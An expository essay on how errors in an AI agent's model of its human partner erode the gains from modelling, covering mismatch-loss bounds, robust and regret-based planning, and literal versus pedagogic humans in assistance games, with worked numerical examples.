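# Why the benefits of modeling a human partner vanish when the model is slightly wrong

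## What a partner model is and how it can be slightly wrong

In research on cooperation between people and machines, a partner model is a program's prediction of what the person working with it will do in each situation. A robot that hands over tools needs such a prediction, as does an assistant that finishes a person's code. Designers can build a detailed model from recordings of people and have the program plan around it, or they can simply assume that the person acts about as well as possible. People do not act that well, so the detailed model is usually the better choice when it is exactly right. But no model of a person is exactly right, and in several studies most or all of the benefit disappeared when the model was slightly wrong.

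Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, which used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Their planner beat one that assumed an optimal partner, provided it could plan with an exact copy of its simulated partner. When they gave it a near copy, built from other recordings in the same collection, it got stuck in loops and often scored little or nothing. This was partly because the programs always took their most likely action, which kept the planning computation manageable but left no random variation to break a loop. Agents in the same study that learned by trial and error alongside the near copy did benefit from it. A slightly wrong model is therefore only sometimes worthless, and a few definitions are needed to identify when.

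### Modeling gain and mismatch loss

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation. A person has one in this sense, whether or not anyone could write it down. The partner model is the agent's guess at that policy, and a fitted model is a guess that someone has estimated from data on a particular person or group. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, write U(H, R) for the payoff when a human with policy H works with a robot with policy R. Both parties want this number to be high. A best response to H, written BR(H), is a robot policy that does at least as well with H as any other robot policy would:

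U(H, BR(H)) ≥ U(H, R) for every R

The robot does not have H. It has a model, M, so it works out BR(M) and then meets H. Let R₀ be a policy that uses no specific model of the partner. Two differences then matter:

modeling gain = U(H, BR(H)) − U(H, R₀)

mismatch loss = U(H, BR(H)) − U(H, BR(M))

The modeling gain minus the mismatch loss is U(H, BR(M)) − U(H, R₀), because the term for perfect knowledge cancels. A fitted model is worth using only if this difference is positive, meaning that the loss is smaller than the gain. If R₀ earns 60 points with some partner and the best response earns 80, a model that leads the robot to 75 loses 5 of the 20 points available and is still worth using. A model that leads it to 50 loses 30, and the robot would have done better with R₀. The gain and the loss are both differences in payoff, and neither directly measures how closely M resembles H.

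By definition, the mismatch loss cannot be negative if the robot finds the best response, but practical planners often don't find it. In the driving simulations in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), the robot sometimes earned more reward with a wrong model than with a more accurate one, because the wrong model's errors happened to offset the effect of planning only a few steps ahead.

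The shared payoff also matters a great deal, because it means a human's mistake can hurt the AI. Carroll and colleagues show this with two small game trees. In each, the AI moves left or right, and then the human does the same. In the competitive tree, the AI wants a high number and the human wants a low one. The AI plans for an opponent who makes no mistakes and goes right, expecting 3. The human blunders, and the AI gets 7. In any two-player game of pure conflict, an AI that plans this way picks the branch whose worst outcome is least bad, so an opponent's mistake can only raise its score. In the cooperative tree, both players receive the same number. The AI goes left because a partner who plays well will then secure 8, the best result available. The human takes the wrong turn, and both get 1, the worst result in the tree.

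The fall from 8 to 1 overstates the mismatch loss, since the AI could not have gotten 8 with this partner. We can still use the tree to work out how much error it takes to cause a loss. If the partner goes wrong at that point with probability p, moving left is worth 8 − 7p on average. Suppose the other branch offered a certain 5. The AI should then switch once p passes 3/7, or about 0.43. If p is really 0.45 and the model puts it at 0.40, the AI goes left for an average of 4.85 when it could have had 5. The loss is only 0.15, and a small error on a single decision with modest stakes could hardly cause a large one. A large loss requires something more, such as a long run of decisions, or an error that is small on average but large in the one situation that matters.

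### Two meanings of "near-optimal"

The usual alternative to a detailed model is the near-optimal assumption, and the phrase covers two separate ideas.

The coordination assumption is that the partner will carry out their half of the best joint plan. The simpler planner in the cooking game relied on it. Agents that train only with copies of themselves in effect rely on it too, because they learn to expect a partner who does what they would do. The assumption holds only if the partner is competent and has settled on the same plan, and there may be several equally good plans. For example, two people who meet in a corridor can both step aside and still collide. *NestRL* (2026) reports that agents that had trained together lost far more of their success rate with unfamiliar partners than agents from a training method meant to produce adaptation. The likely reason is that the co-trained agents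 depended on conventions they shared only with their training partners.

The inference assumption is that the partner is pursuing a goal the agent does not know, and pursuing it fairly well, so that what they do is evidence of what they want. Milli and Dragan find this assumption behind methods that learn a person's objective from demonstrations, comparisons or corrections. It requires no joint plan at all. Its standard mathematical form is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of a choice c rises exponentially with its reward r(c):

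P(c) ∝ exp(β · r(c))

At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit they always choose the best option. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) connects this formula with the everyday sense of "near-optimal". If an observer knows only that a person's expected reward falls short of the best possible by ε, then the maximum-entropy distribution, which builds in no further assumptions, is the Boltzmann distribution. A larger ε means a smaller β.

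Evidence against the coordination assumption doesn't undermine the inference assumption. The planner in the cooking game did badly partly because it planned for a partner who moved optimally, when its actual partner was much slower. An onlooker could still have worked out that a slow cook walking towards the pot with an onion wanted to make soup.

The inference assumption can also fail. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained assistants for a Minecraft building task set up as an assistance game, in which human and machine share a payoff that only the human knows (here, the blueprint of a house). The assistants were trained with eight different simulated humans, and each assistant was then tested with all eight. Those trained with near-optimal builders did worst.

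### The ways a model can be wrong

The simplest error is in the assumed noise level, which β sets in the Boltzmann formula. If two options differ in reward by one unit, the formula predicts that the person will choose the better one 73 percent of the time with β = 1 and about 95 percent with β = 3. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that earlier work often fixed β at 1 or another convenient value, although demonstrating a task can be much harder than comparing two attempts at it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes a fixed β as standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that tunes language models on people's choices between outputs.

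Other errors are systematic, and adding noise to the model does not describe them well. Swamy and colleagues constructed several examples for driving. Their original simulated driver planned five steps ahead and cared about progress, smooth control, and distance from other cars and the edges of the road. The robot used a theory-of-mind model, which derives behavior from assumed goals and planning, and at first its assumptions matched the driver exactly. The researchers then changed the driver but not the assumptions. One altered driver planned only one step ahead. Another disliked having a car in the blind spot, a preference the robot's model did not include. An "aggressive" driver wanted to be just in front of the robot's car, while the model assumed the driver wanted to keep clear of it.

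*Human irrationality* (2021) represents departures from rationality as adjustable parameters. One controls how optimistic or pessimistic the simulated person is, and setting it to zero makes them rational again. Another controls how much more they weigh losses than gains. Researchers can use these parameters to measure how wrong a partner model is, but only for kinds of error that somebody has already thought of.

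False beliefs are easy to mistake for noise. A person who looks for the scissors in the wrong drawer has an ordinary goal and a sensible plan, but is wrong about where the scissors are. A noise model treats the wrong drawer as a random slip, while a model of beliefs predicts that the person will go to the same drawer tomorrow. Swamy and colleagues included a driver with blind spots, who behaved sensibly given the cars in view. *More Than Irrational* (2025) applies the idea to memory. Limited memory produces biased beliefs, and a user who acts optimally on those beliefs still behaves poorly. In simulations, its method recovered the size of a user's memory from the user's actions, which is more useful to an assistant than a general allowance for irrationality.

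A model can also be right about people in general and wrong about the person at hand. The best evidence comes from chess, where the records are enormous. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) started from Maia, a network that predicts the moves of typical players at a given strength, and tuned copies of it on the games of individuals. This raised accuracy on a player's own moves by more than 4 percentage points on average. The tuned models could also identify, 98 percent of the time, which of 400 players had played a set of 100 games. Models of typical players have kept improving, and *Amadeus* (2026) gives the move-matching accuracy of the newer Maia-3 as 57.1 percent. Some of the remaining mismatches are not model error, because even a perfect model of a player's policy would sometimes mispredict a player who varies their moves.

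People also change, sometimes in response to the agent itself. In a cooperative card game that penalizes playing too early, *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) found that human players improved their success rate over the game with all five types of partner, which no group of AI players did consistently. A model that was accurate when the person was recorded can therefore become inaccurate within a session. Carroll and colleagues note that their cloned players never adapted, so an agent training with them could not learn that real people do. After researchers swapped one simulated cook for another with different habits, the agent in *CooT* (2025) took 3.67 episodes on average, and never more than six, to recover its score, and until then it was acting on a wrong model of its partner.

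### Measuring the error

Researchers measure the distance between a model and a partner in several ways, and these measures can give conflicting results. For example, a partner might turn left 90 percent of the time and right 10 percent. Model A assigns these turns probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, and model B assigns them 100 and 0 percent.

Prediction accuracy is the share of actions that the model's top guess gets right. The top guess is left for both models, so both score 90 percent, as would the partner's true policy. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, which equals the largest gap between the partner's and the model's probabilities for any event. It is 0.1 for both models. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's probability, weighted by how often the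 partner takes each action. It is about 0.04 for model A but infinite for model B, because B assigns zero probability to a right turn, which the partner sometimes makes. If a right turn means a collision, this difference matters more than the models' equal scores on the other two measures.

Most studies of recorded people report cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action the person took. It equals the KL divergence plus the person's unpredictability, so even a perfect model rarely scores zero. Agents trained with copies of themselves were so often confident and wrong that Carroll and colleagues had to set a minimum of 0.001 on the probability every model gave to the correct action. Milli and Dragan construct a case showing that a model can be better at predicting behavior but worse at inferring the goal behind it.

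All these figures are averages over a set of situations, usually the recorded ones. A model that is completely wrong in one recorded situation out of a hundred can have an average total variation of only 0.01. The situations that come up later may also differ from the recorded ones. Behavior cloning, which trains a network to copy recorded human actions, is the standard example. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that small early deviations carry the network into situations where it has little to imitate, so it deviates further. The classic bound on the reward lost is proportional to R × H × (error rate), where H is the number of steps and R is the range of the total reward. If every step gives a reward, R grows with H, and doubling the task's length quadruples the bound at the same error rate.

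That bound is pessimistic for some methods. Foster and colleagues prove that training on the logarithmic loss, or cross-entropy, reduces the growth to linear when the demonstrator is deterministic and follows one rule throughout. Their proof assumes that the network could represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, which is a strong assumption when the demonstrator is a person. For continuous actions such as steering, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task unless the recordings cover enough situations.

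In the Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues, the simulated human that best predicted people's next action was worse at imitating a person building a house than a slightly weaker predictor was. Of the eight simulated humans compared, a clone had the lowest cross-entropy with real people building alone, at 1.89, against 6.85 and 12.23 for the near-optimal builders. But when the clone built alone for 20 minutes, it finished 71 percent of the house on average, while real people finished 95 percent. A hybrid that added planning to the clone predicted single actions slightly less well, with a cross-entropy of 1.98, but completed 91 percent.

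Planning against a model adds a further problem, because the agent's own actions help determine which situations arise. A best response steers toward situations with the highest predicted reward, and some of those predictions are high only because the model is wrong there. Carroll and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning will exploit such errors in a cloned partner. Recordings of people playing with each other may contain few or none of these situations, so a low error on the recordings does not rule out such errors.

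## Proofs about acting on a wrong partner model

Suppose an agent has to commit to an action before it sees which way its partner turns. A tailored action pays 10 if the partner goes left and −40 if not. A safe action pays 6 whatever the partner does. If the partner goes left with probability p, the tailored action is worth

10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40

A fitted model estimates p at 0.95. If that estimate is right, the tailored action is worth 7.5 and the modeling gain is 1.5. If the true p is 0.92, the tailored action is worth exactly 6, the same as ignoring the model. If the true p is 0.85, the tailored action is worth only 2.5, so an agent that plans for 0.95 gets 3.5 less than it would have by ignoring the model.

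The largest error this agent can tolerate is the gain divided by the spread between the two payoffs, or 1.5/50 = 0.03. Most people would call a model of human behavior good if it were off by three percentage points. The tolerance depends on the stakes as well as the model. If a wrong guess paid 0 instead of −40, the gain would be 3.5, the spread 10, and the tolerance 0.35.

Errors in the other direction do less harm here. If the model's estimate of p is 0.90 when the true value is 0.95, the agent takes the safe action and gives up 1.5. The safe action is at most 4 worse than the best choice, while the tailored action can be 46 worse.

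### How the possible loss grows with time

Most tasks have far too many policies to compare one by one. A general argument needs only one number, d, which is the most that any policy's payoff can differ between the modeled partner M and the real partner H. Three steps then bound the mismatch loss:

U(H, BR(H)) ≤ U(M, BR(H)) + d

U(M, BR(H)) ≤ U(M, BR(M))

U(M, BR(M)) ≤ U(H, BR(M)) + d

The first and third lines each replace one partner with the other, which loses at most d. The second line holds because BR(M) is by definition the best policy against M. Together, the three lines show that the mismatch loss is at most 2d. Lobel and Parr (2024) give this argument in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* for a planner with an inaccurate model of its environment. It also applies here because a partner with a fixed policy is part of the environment from the agent's perspective.

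The loss reaches 2d when the model overestimates the chosen policy's value by d and underestimates the rejected policy's value by d. For example, if two policies are worth 10 and 6 and the model values both at 8, then d is 2, and an agent that breaks the tie the wrong way loses 4. By the same reasoning, if the predicted gain over R₀ is at least 2d, the best response to the model cannot do worse than R₀. In the opening example, a predicted gain of d was enough because the safe action's payoff does not depend on the partner, so errors in the partner model do not affect it.

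In a task with many steps, d depends on how errors accumulate. Let e be the largest total variation between the model's and the partner's action probabilities in any situation. Now imagine the same agent working with the real partner in one run and with the model in another. The random choices in the two runs can be matched so that, as long as both are in the same situation, the partners act differently with probability at most e. By step t the runs have had t chances to part, so the probability that they have done so is at most te. Once they have parted, each step's reward can differ by as much as Rmax, if rewards lie between 0 and Rmax. Adding up over T steps gives

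d ≤ e·Rmax·(1 + 2 + … + T) = e·Rmax·T(T + 1)/2

With e = 0.01, Rmax = 1 and T = 10, the formula gives 0.55 out of a possible 10. The bound on the mismatch loss is twice that, or 1.1. At T = 400 the formula gives 802, which is more than twice the total reward available, so it is uninformative. The bound on the loss stops being informative at about 100 steps, where it reaches the total reward available.

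Part of the problem is that te passes 1 after 100 steps, which no probability can do. Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking the probability that the runs are still together, which is at least (1 − e)ᵗ. Their bound is 0.53 at T = 10 and about 303 at T = 400, and it never exceeds the maximum. But the bound on the loss is twice as large, so at T = 400 it is still above the maximum of 400. It becomes vacuous at roughly 160 steps.

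Lobel and Parr's bound on d cannot be improved without further assumptions, because they construct a worst case that attains it, in which a mistake cannot be undone. The case has two states, one that gives a reward of 1 at every step and one that gives no reward and has no exit. The real process stays in the first state forever, while the modeled process has a small probability of moving to the second at each step.

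Recoverable mistakes lose much less reward. If each one loses at most k steps' worth before the work is back on course, then d is at most e·k·Rmax·T. With k = 5, the loss in the long task above is at most 20 out of 400, instead of 303. This difference helps explain the low scores in Carroll and colleagues' cooking game. Every mistake in the game could be repaired, but two programs stuck in a loop had in effect reached the state with no exit.

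*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) gives a version of the bound specifically for partners. It studies agents that must cooperate with strangers without agreeing on anything beforehand. The distance between two partners is the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities, taken in the situation where that sum is largest. If this distance is below ε, switching from one partner to the other changes any policy's payoff by less than εT²ρ/2, where T is the number of steps in the task and ρ is the largest absolute reward in a step. The policy's regret, meaning its shortfall from the best that anyone could achieve with that partner, changes by less than εT²ρ. A best response to the model has no regret with the modeled partner, so its regret with the real one, which is the mismatch loss, is less than εT²ρ. Like the earlier bound,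 this one grows with the square of the task's length.

### Whether a slight error costs only slightly

Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, are more optimistic about games such as poker. They write that if a player's model of the opponent is slightly off, "we will do only slightly worse" even with a full best response. They prove that if every probability in the model is within ε/(MN) of the truth, where M is the largest absolute payoff and N is the number of actions, then a given strategy's payoff against the model is within ε of its payoff against the real opponent.

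The proof bounds d, because it compares how one strategy does against two opponents. Mismatch loss instead compares the best response to the model with the best response to the real opponent. The three-line argument above extends the result to mismatch loss, with a bound twice as large. In any fixed, finite game, the loss therefore goes to zero as the error does, so the claim is correct for such games.

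A player can't tell from the continuity claim alone whether an error of, say, 1 percent is small enough. In the opening example, M is 40 and N is 2, so by the formula, keeping the change in payoff within 1.5 requires an error below 1.5/80, or about 0.019. This is stricter than the exact tolerance of 0.03 but of the same order. The formula quickly becomes impractical for long games because the sum in the proof runs over the opponent's complete strategies. Ten successive choices between two actions allow 1,024 plans, even if the plans can't depend on what happens during the game. The bound that grows with T² is much better suited to such games, but for an error of 1 percent it too stops being useful at around 100 steps.

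Ganzfried and Sun also explain why a model may be more than slightly off. The opponent may be improving, may have noticed the attempt to exploit them, or may have played cautiously at first to mislead. Even if the opponent's strategy never changes, a small sample of noisy play will rarely reveal it exactly.

Control engineers met a similar problem in the 1970s. A linear-quadratic regulator controls a system that follows linear equations, minimizing a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared effort. If the controller has the system's exact state, the system is guaranteed to stay stable even when the controller's commands take effect at half or double their intended strength. In practice, engineers have to estimate the state from noisy measurements, and the optimal estimator for this is the Kalman filter. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no such guarantee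 remains when the regulator is combined with a Kalman filter.

Doyle's example has only two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w

Without control, both variables drift away from zero at a growing rate. The controller chooses u, which acts only on x₂, and observes only a noisy measurement of x₁. A random disturbance w of intensity σ affects both variables. Commands take effect with strength m, which the designer assumes is 1. The controller minimizes the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger q gives deviations more weight.

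The optimal controller multiplies the estimated state by f = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal estimator corrects itself after each surprise by a factor k = 2 + √(4 + σ). Doyle shows that the combined system can be stable only if 1 + (1 − m)fk is positive, which means that

m < 1 + 1/(fk)

With q = σ = 1, the system becomes unstable if commands are about 5.6 percent stronger than assumed. With both at 100, the threshold falls to 0.7 percent, and with both at 10,000 to about 0.01 percent. A second condition limits how much weaker the commands can be, and that margin also shrinks towards zero. The estimator predicts the effect of each command assuming that m is 1. When m differs, the controller reacts to wrong estimates, and the factors f and k amplify the error each time around the loop. In this example, lowering the penalty on effort or assuming larger disturbances makes the controller more sensitive,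 although engineers had often made these changes hoping to make it less so.

This result is consistent with the continuity claim. For any fixed q and σ, Doyle's system tolerates some error, but no single margin, however small, holds for every such system, so designers have to test each one. Similarly, an agent that infers its partner's behavior optimally and plans optimally from that inference is not guaranteed to be robust.

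The analogy with a human partner has limits. The state of an unstable linear system grows without bound, while a team in a cooking game can lose no more than the points available. Doyle's m is also constant, whereas people can react to a robot's mistakes. A driver who sees a robot misjudge the gap can brake, or can swerve in a way that makes things worse. Doyle proved that fragile cases exist, but not how common they are among controllers, let alone among robots that work with people.

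### Errors outside the recorded situations

The bounds so far assume that the model's error is at most e in every situation that any policy could reach, but tests on recordings measure only the average error. If a model is completely wrong in one recorded situation out of a hundred and right in the rest, its average error is 0.01, but the e in the formula is 1. If the plan built on that model spends half its time in the bad situation, the average error under that plan is about 0.5.

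*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a version of the bound that separates these effects. One term is the model's average error on its data, and the other is the distance between the policy being evaluated and the policy that collected the data. The compounding is again quadratic, which the survey gives as the reason some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time with a learned model. The data for a model of a person usually come from that person playing with an earlier partner. A best response that repeats what the earlier partner did keeps the second term small but gains little. A large gain from modeling would have to come from the agent finding something new to do, which makes the second term large.

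Choosing the plan with the highest predicted value adds to the problem even when the model has no bias. Suppose twenty plans are each worth 6, and the model overrates or underrates each by 1, independently and with equal probability. The chosen plan is almost certainly overrated, since the chance that the model underrates all twenty is about one in a million. An agent with a safe option worth 6.5 would almost always turn it down for a plan predicted to be worth 7 but actually worth 6. With only one plan to consider, it would make that mistake half the time. A more powerful planner considers more plans, so it is more likely to choose one that the model overrates.

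The usual remedy is to collect new data while acting on the model, refit it, and repeat. Swamy and colleagues point out two drawbacks. People have to put up with the robot while its model is still poor, which may be unsafe or put them off using it. The process also may not converge on the right policy, because the robot may never try the action that would expose the error. For example, if a robot car's model wrongly predicts that the driver behind will not make room, the car never merges, so it never sees the driver make room.

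### Planning for a range of partners

If nobody can guarantee that e is small, the agent can plan for more than one partner, but being unsure about the partner doesn't by itself make an expected-payoff maximizer cautious. Ganzfried and Sun prove that a strategy's payoff against a probability distribution over opponents equals its payoff against the average opponent. If the agent in the opening example thinks p is equally likely to be 0.90 or 1.00, the average is 0.95 and the tailored action is still worth 7.5. The uncertainty would matter only if the agent could learn which partner it had before committing to an action.

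Robust planning replaces the average with the worst case in a set. It starts from a Markov decision process, which describes a task by its states, its actions, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Once the designer fixes a partner model, the partner's choices are part of those probabilities. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, allow a whole set of probabilities P(s, a) for each state s and action a. The planner then works backwards from the end of the task, using

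V(s, t) = maxₐ min over p in P(s, a) of Eₚ[r + V(s′, t + 1)]

Here V(s, t) is the value of state s at time t, r is the immediate reward, and s′ is the next state. For each action, the planner finds the least favorable probabilities in the set. It then picks the action with the best worst case.

If the set in the opening example allows anything from 90 to 100 percent left, the tailored action's worst case is 50 × 0.90 − 40 = 5, so the safe action has the better worst case, at 6. If the model's 95 percent was right, choosing the safe action gives up 1.5, which is the whole gain from modeling. Within the set, the safe action earns at most 1 more than the tailored action, at 90 percent, and at most 4 less, at 100 percent. A narrower set of 93 to 97 percent leaves the tailored action in place, since its worst case is then 6.5. The payoff lost to robustness therefore depends heavily on where the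 set comes from.

Both papers derive the set from data. Nilim and El Ghaoui include every probability that makes the observations reasonably likely, which amounts to a limit on the KL divergence between the observed frequencies and the candidate. The limit tightens as observations accumulate. If the partner has gone left 95 percent of the time, the agent needs about 275 observations before a 95 percent confidence region of this kind excludes 0.92, the point at which the tailored action stops being worthwhile. Few applications outside games will have that many observations of one person in one situation, and the calculation also assumes that the person doesn't change in the meantime.

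The backward calculation also needs an assumption that Iyengar calls rectangularity, which means that the worst case in one state does not limit the worst case in another. In effect, an adversary can choose again at every step. Nilim and El Ghaoui contrast this with an adversary who must choose only once. That case is often more realistic but seems hard to solve, so they use the step-by-step version as a pessimistic substitute.

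The difference can be large with a person. Suppose the partner and the agent face ten decisions like the one in the opening example. The agent knows that the partner goes left 95 percent of the time on average over the ten, though the probability for any one decision may be anywhere from 90 to 100 percent. Whatever the individual probabilities, ten tailored actions have an expected total of 75. A rectangular set ignores the average and allows 90 percent at all ten decisions, which lowers the worst-case expected total to 50, so the robust planner chooses the safe actions, which earn 60. Iyengar acknowledges that this kind of adversary is not always appropriate.

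A robust policy can give up much less reward when only a few of the agent's many decisions are critical. Iyengar tested this on randomly generated problems in which the agent decides at each step whether to stop and collect a reward or accept a penalty to continue. With sets at the 95 percent confidence level, the robust policy earned about 15 percent less than the ordinary one when the estimated probabilities were right, but more than two and a half times as much in the worst case within the sets. Iyengar suggests that this is because the two policies differed in only a few states. The worst-case comparison favors the robust policy, however, because it uses the same sets that the policy was designed for. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, report a large improvement in worst-case travel time in a route-planning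 example, even with only a crude guess at the amount of uncertainty.

Robust planning takes only modest extra computation. In Iyengar's timings, a robust calculation by repeated updating took about twice as long as an ordinary one for a problem with 500 states. The hard part of robust planning is choosing the set.

### Worst cases with a cooperative partner

In a game of pure conflict, the designer can let the set include every possible opponent. The worst case could really happen because the opponent wants it, and the resulting policy guarantees the value of the game. The same approach is useless with a partner who shares the agent's goal. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, the tailored action's worst case is −40, and no amount of evidence about the partner will make the agent choose it. The problem is worse when a task needs two people, such as carrying a table. Every policy scores zero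 if the partner refuses to lift, so the worst case doesn't distinguish good policies from bad ones.

Less extreme forms of caution also push the agent towards the safe action. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by pursuing a stag together, but each can catch a hare alone. If hunting the stag yields c with a partner's help and s without it, and hunting the hare always yields h, a hunter should pursue the stag only if the partner will do so with probability at least (h − s)/(c − s). With the payoffs of the opening example, this is 46/50, or 0.92 again. The paper shows that an agent that penalizes variable returns needs a higher probability than this, because only the return from hunting the stag varies.

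In the opening example, if the agent subtracts a tenth of the standard deviation from each action's expected payoff, the threshold rises from 0.92 to about 0.943. This narrows the gap between the threshold and the model's estimate of 0.95 from three percentage points to less than one. A penalty of 0.15 standard deviations rules out the tailored action even at an estimate of 0.95.

Ganguly and colleagues propose leaving the payoffs unchanged and making the agent learn more slowly from its cooperative moves when the partner is hard to predict. Their experiments are hard to interpret because they treat positive values of the caution parameter as risk-averse in the theory but label a positive value risk-seeking in the main experiment.

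*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) reaches a related result by distorting beliefs. It considers a player who has a best guess about how altruistic the other player is but does not fully trust it. Using a standard method from robust control, the player shifts probability towards unfavorable cases, with weights that grow exponentially in how bad the cases are. The rule for when to cooperate has the same form but uses the pessimistic belief instead of the original one. In the opening example, this kind of distortion would multiply the odds against "left" by exp(50/θ), where a smaller θ means more distrust. At θ = 50, the belief in "left" falls from 95 to about 87 percent, and the tailored action is then worth less than 4.

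A designer can keep the worst case informative by limiting which partners it includes. *ROTATE* (2025) trains an agent against the teammates with whom its regret is highest, but considers only competent teammates, which rules out saboteurs. Restricted Nash response, a compromise used in poker research, assumes that the opponent follows the model most of the time and otherwise plays the most damaging reply. Some robots widen their predictions when a person stops behaving as expected.

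The other choice is whether to maximize the worst payoff or minimize the largest regret. A partner with whom no policy can succeed doesn't affect the largest regret, because every policy has zero regret with that partner. In the opening example, if the set contains partners who choose left 90 to 100 percent of the time, the largest regret is 1 for the tailored action and 4 for the safe action. An agent that minimizes its largest regret therefore picks the tailored action, while one that maximizes its worst payoff picks the safe action. The regret-minimizing agent would switch only if the lower end of the set fell below 84 percent. It therefore keeps the gain from modeling over a much wider range, but it loses 3.5 relative to the safe action if the true figure is 85 percent.

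Villin and colleagues compared both criteria in a three-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They trained policies with nine fixed partners, including one who always cooperates, one who always defects, and one who copies the other player's last move. The policy trained for the best worst-case payoff mostly defected. It scored at least 3 points with every partner, but in its worst pairing it fell 9 points short of what was possible. Its training had concentrated on the partner who always defects, so it had learned little about playing with a cooperative one. The policy trained to minimize regret was sure of only 2.26 points, but it never fell more than 3.79 short of what was possible.

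With 512 new partners similar to the original nine, the defecting policy nevertheless had the highest average payoff, 8.34, compared with 7.96 for the regret-minimizing policy. Neither criterion is better in general, because the result depends on which partners appear.

In a cooking game in the same study, maximizing the worst-case payoff worked well when the set of possible partners was limited to ten simulated ones whose training had given them different preferences. With new simulated partners, the policy trained this way scored 196 on average and 66 in its worst pairing. A policy trained on an even mix of the same ten partners scored 151 on average and 34 in its worst pairing. The regret-minimizing policy averaged 172 and did about as well as the first policy in its worst pairing. Calculating regret requires the best achievable score with each partner, which the researchers had to estimate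 by training a separate agent for every pairing.

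## Assistance games: reading people literally or as teachers

The bounds on mismatch loss treat a partner's behavior as something to predict. For an assistant, that behavior is also evidence of what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defined the assistance game. The human and robot share a reward, r(s, a, b; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action a, the robot's action b, and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value.

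Teaching by the human and learning by the robot are worthwhile only because the pair gets more reward when the robot knows θ. The rules don't require either. Inverse reinforcement learning, the older method of inferring goals from behavior, leaves out the human's incentive to teach because it assumes that people act as they would if no robot were watching.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that people can do better than that, using an example about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot concludes that staples are better and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. A human who makes one of each gives up 0.02, but the robot then makes 50 of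 each, worth 50. In general, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), two paperclips to 92θ, and one of each to 51, so the human should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

The robot in this example doesn't need to assume that it is being taught. It makes 90 staples after seeing two staples, and 50 of each after seeing one of each, whichever kind of human it assumes. Teaching also helps little on average. If all values of θ are equally likely, it raises the expected total from 69 to about 69.3, although the gain is close to 5 when θ is near 0.5.

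In a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues again found that a robot expecting ordinary expert behavior learned more from a simulated teacher than from a simulated expert. The expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teacher also visited other good spots. The robot learned most when it expected moderate noise. It learned nothing if it expected random behavior, and under the assumption of perfect behavior, many different goals would have led to the same path.

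### Four pairs of human and robot

Milli and Dragan organize these possibilities into levels. The literal human, H₀, only pursues the goal. The literal robot, R₀, is a best response to H₀. The pedagogic human, H₁, also acts to inform the literal robot, and does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ would. The pedagogic robot, R₁, which some papers call "pragmatic", is a best response to H₁. The literal robot uses the inference form of the near-optimal assumption, and the pedagogic robot uses a more specific partner model.

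Their illustration is a robot that knows people may walk on the pavement but not whether they may walk on the grass. It gives both possibilities a probability of 1/2 and watches one person walk to a destination. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route. If it is forbidden, they take the pavement. When the person takes the pavement, the literal robot therefore calculates

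P(allowed | pavement) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3

A pedagogic human who may use the grass always does so, to show that it is allowed. The pedagogic robot therefore treats a walk on the pavement as proof that grass is forbidden, and its probability for "allowed" falls to 0. But half of the literal humans who may use the grass take the pavement anyway, and the robot wrongly becomes certain that they may not use the grass. Further evidence can't correct it, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. When a pedagogic human takes the pavement, the literal robot makes a milder mistake by leaving a probability of 1/3 on "allowed", which the human has ruled out.

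If the robots only had to name the more likely possibility, they would give the same answers. Their confidence matters once they have another option, such as asking. Suppose a shortcut across the grass would save the pair 6 points if grass is allowed, asking loses them 1 point, and the penalty for trespassing is too large to risk. After the human walks on the pavement, the literal robot still sees a one-in-three chance that grass is allowed. It expects 6/3 − 1 = 1 point from asking, so it asks. The pedagogic robot doesn't ask, because it takes the walk to mean that grass is forbidden. With literal humans, the literal robot averages 2.25 points and the pedagogic robot 1.5. With pedagogic humans, the pedagogic robot averages 3 and the literal robot 2.5, because the literal robot asks a needless question whenever grass is forbidden.

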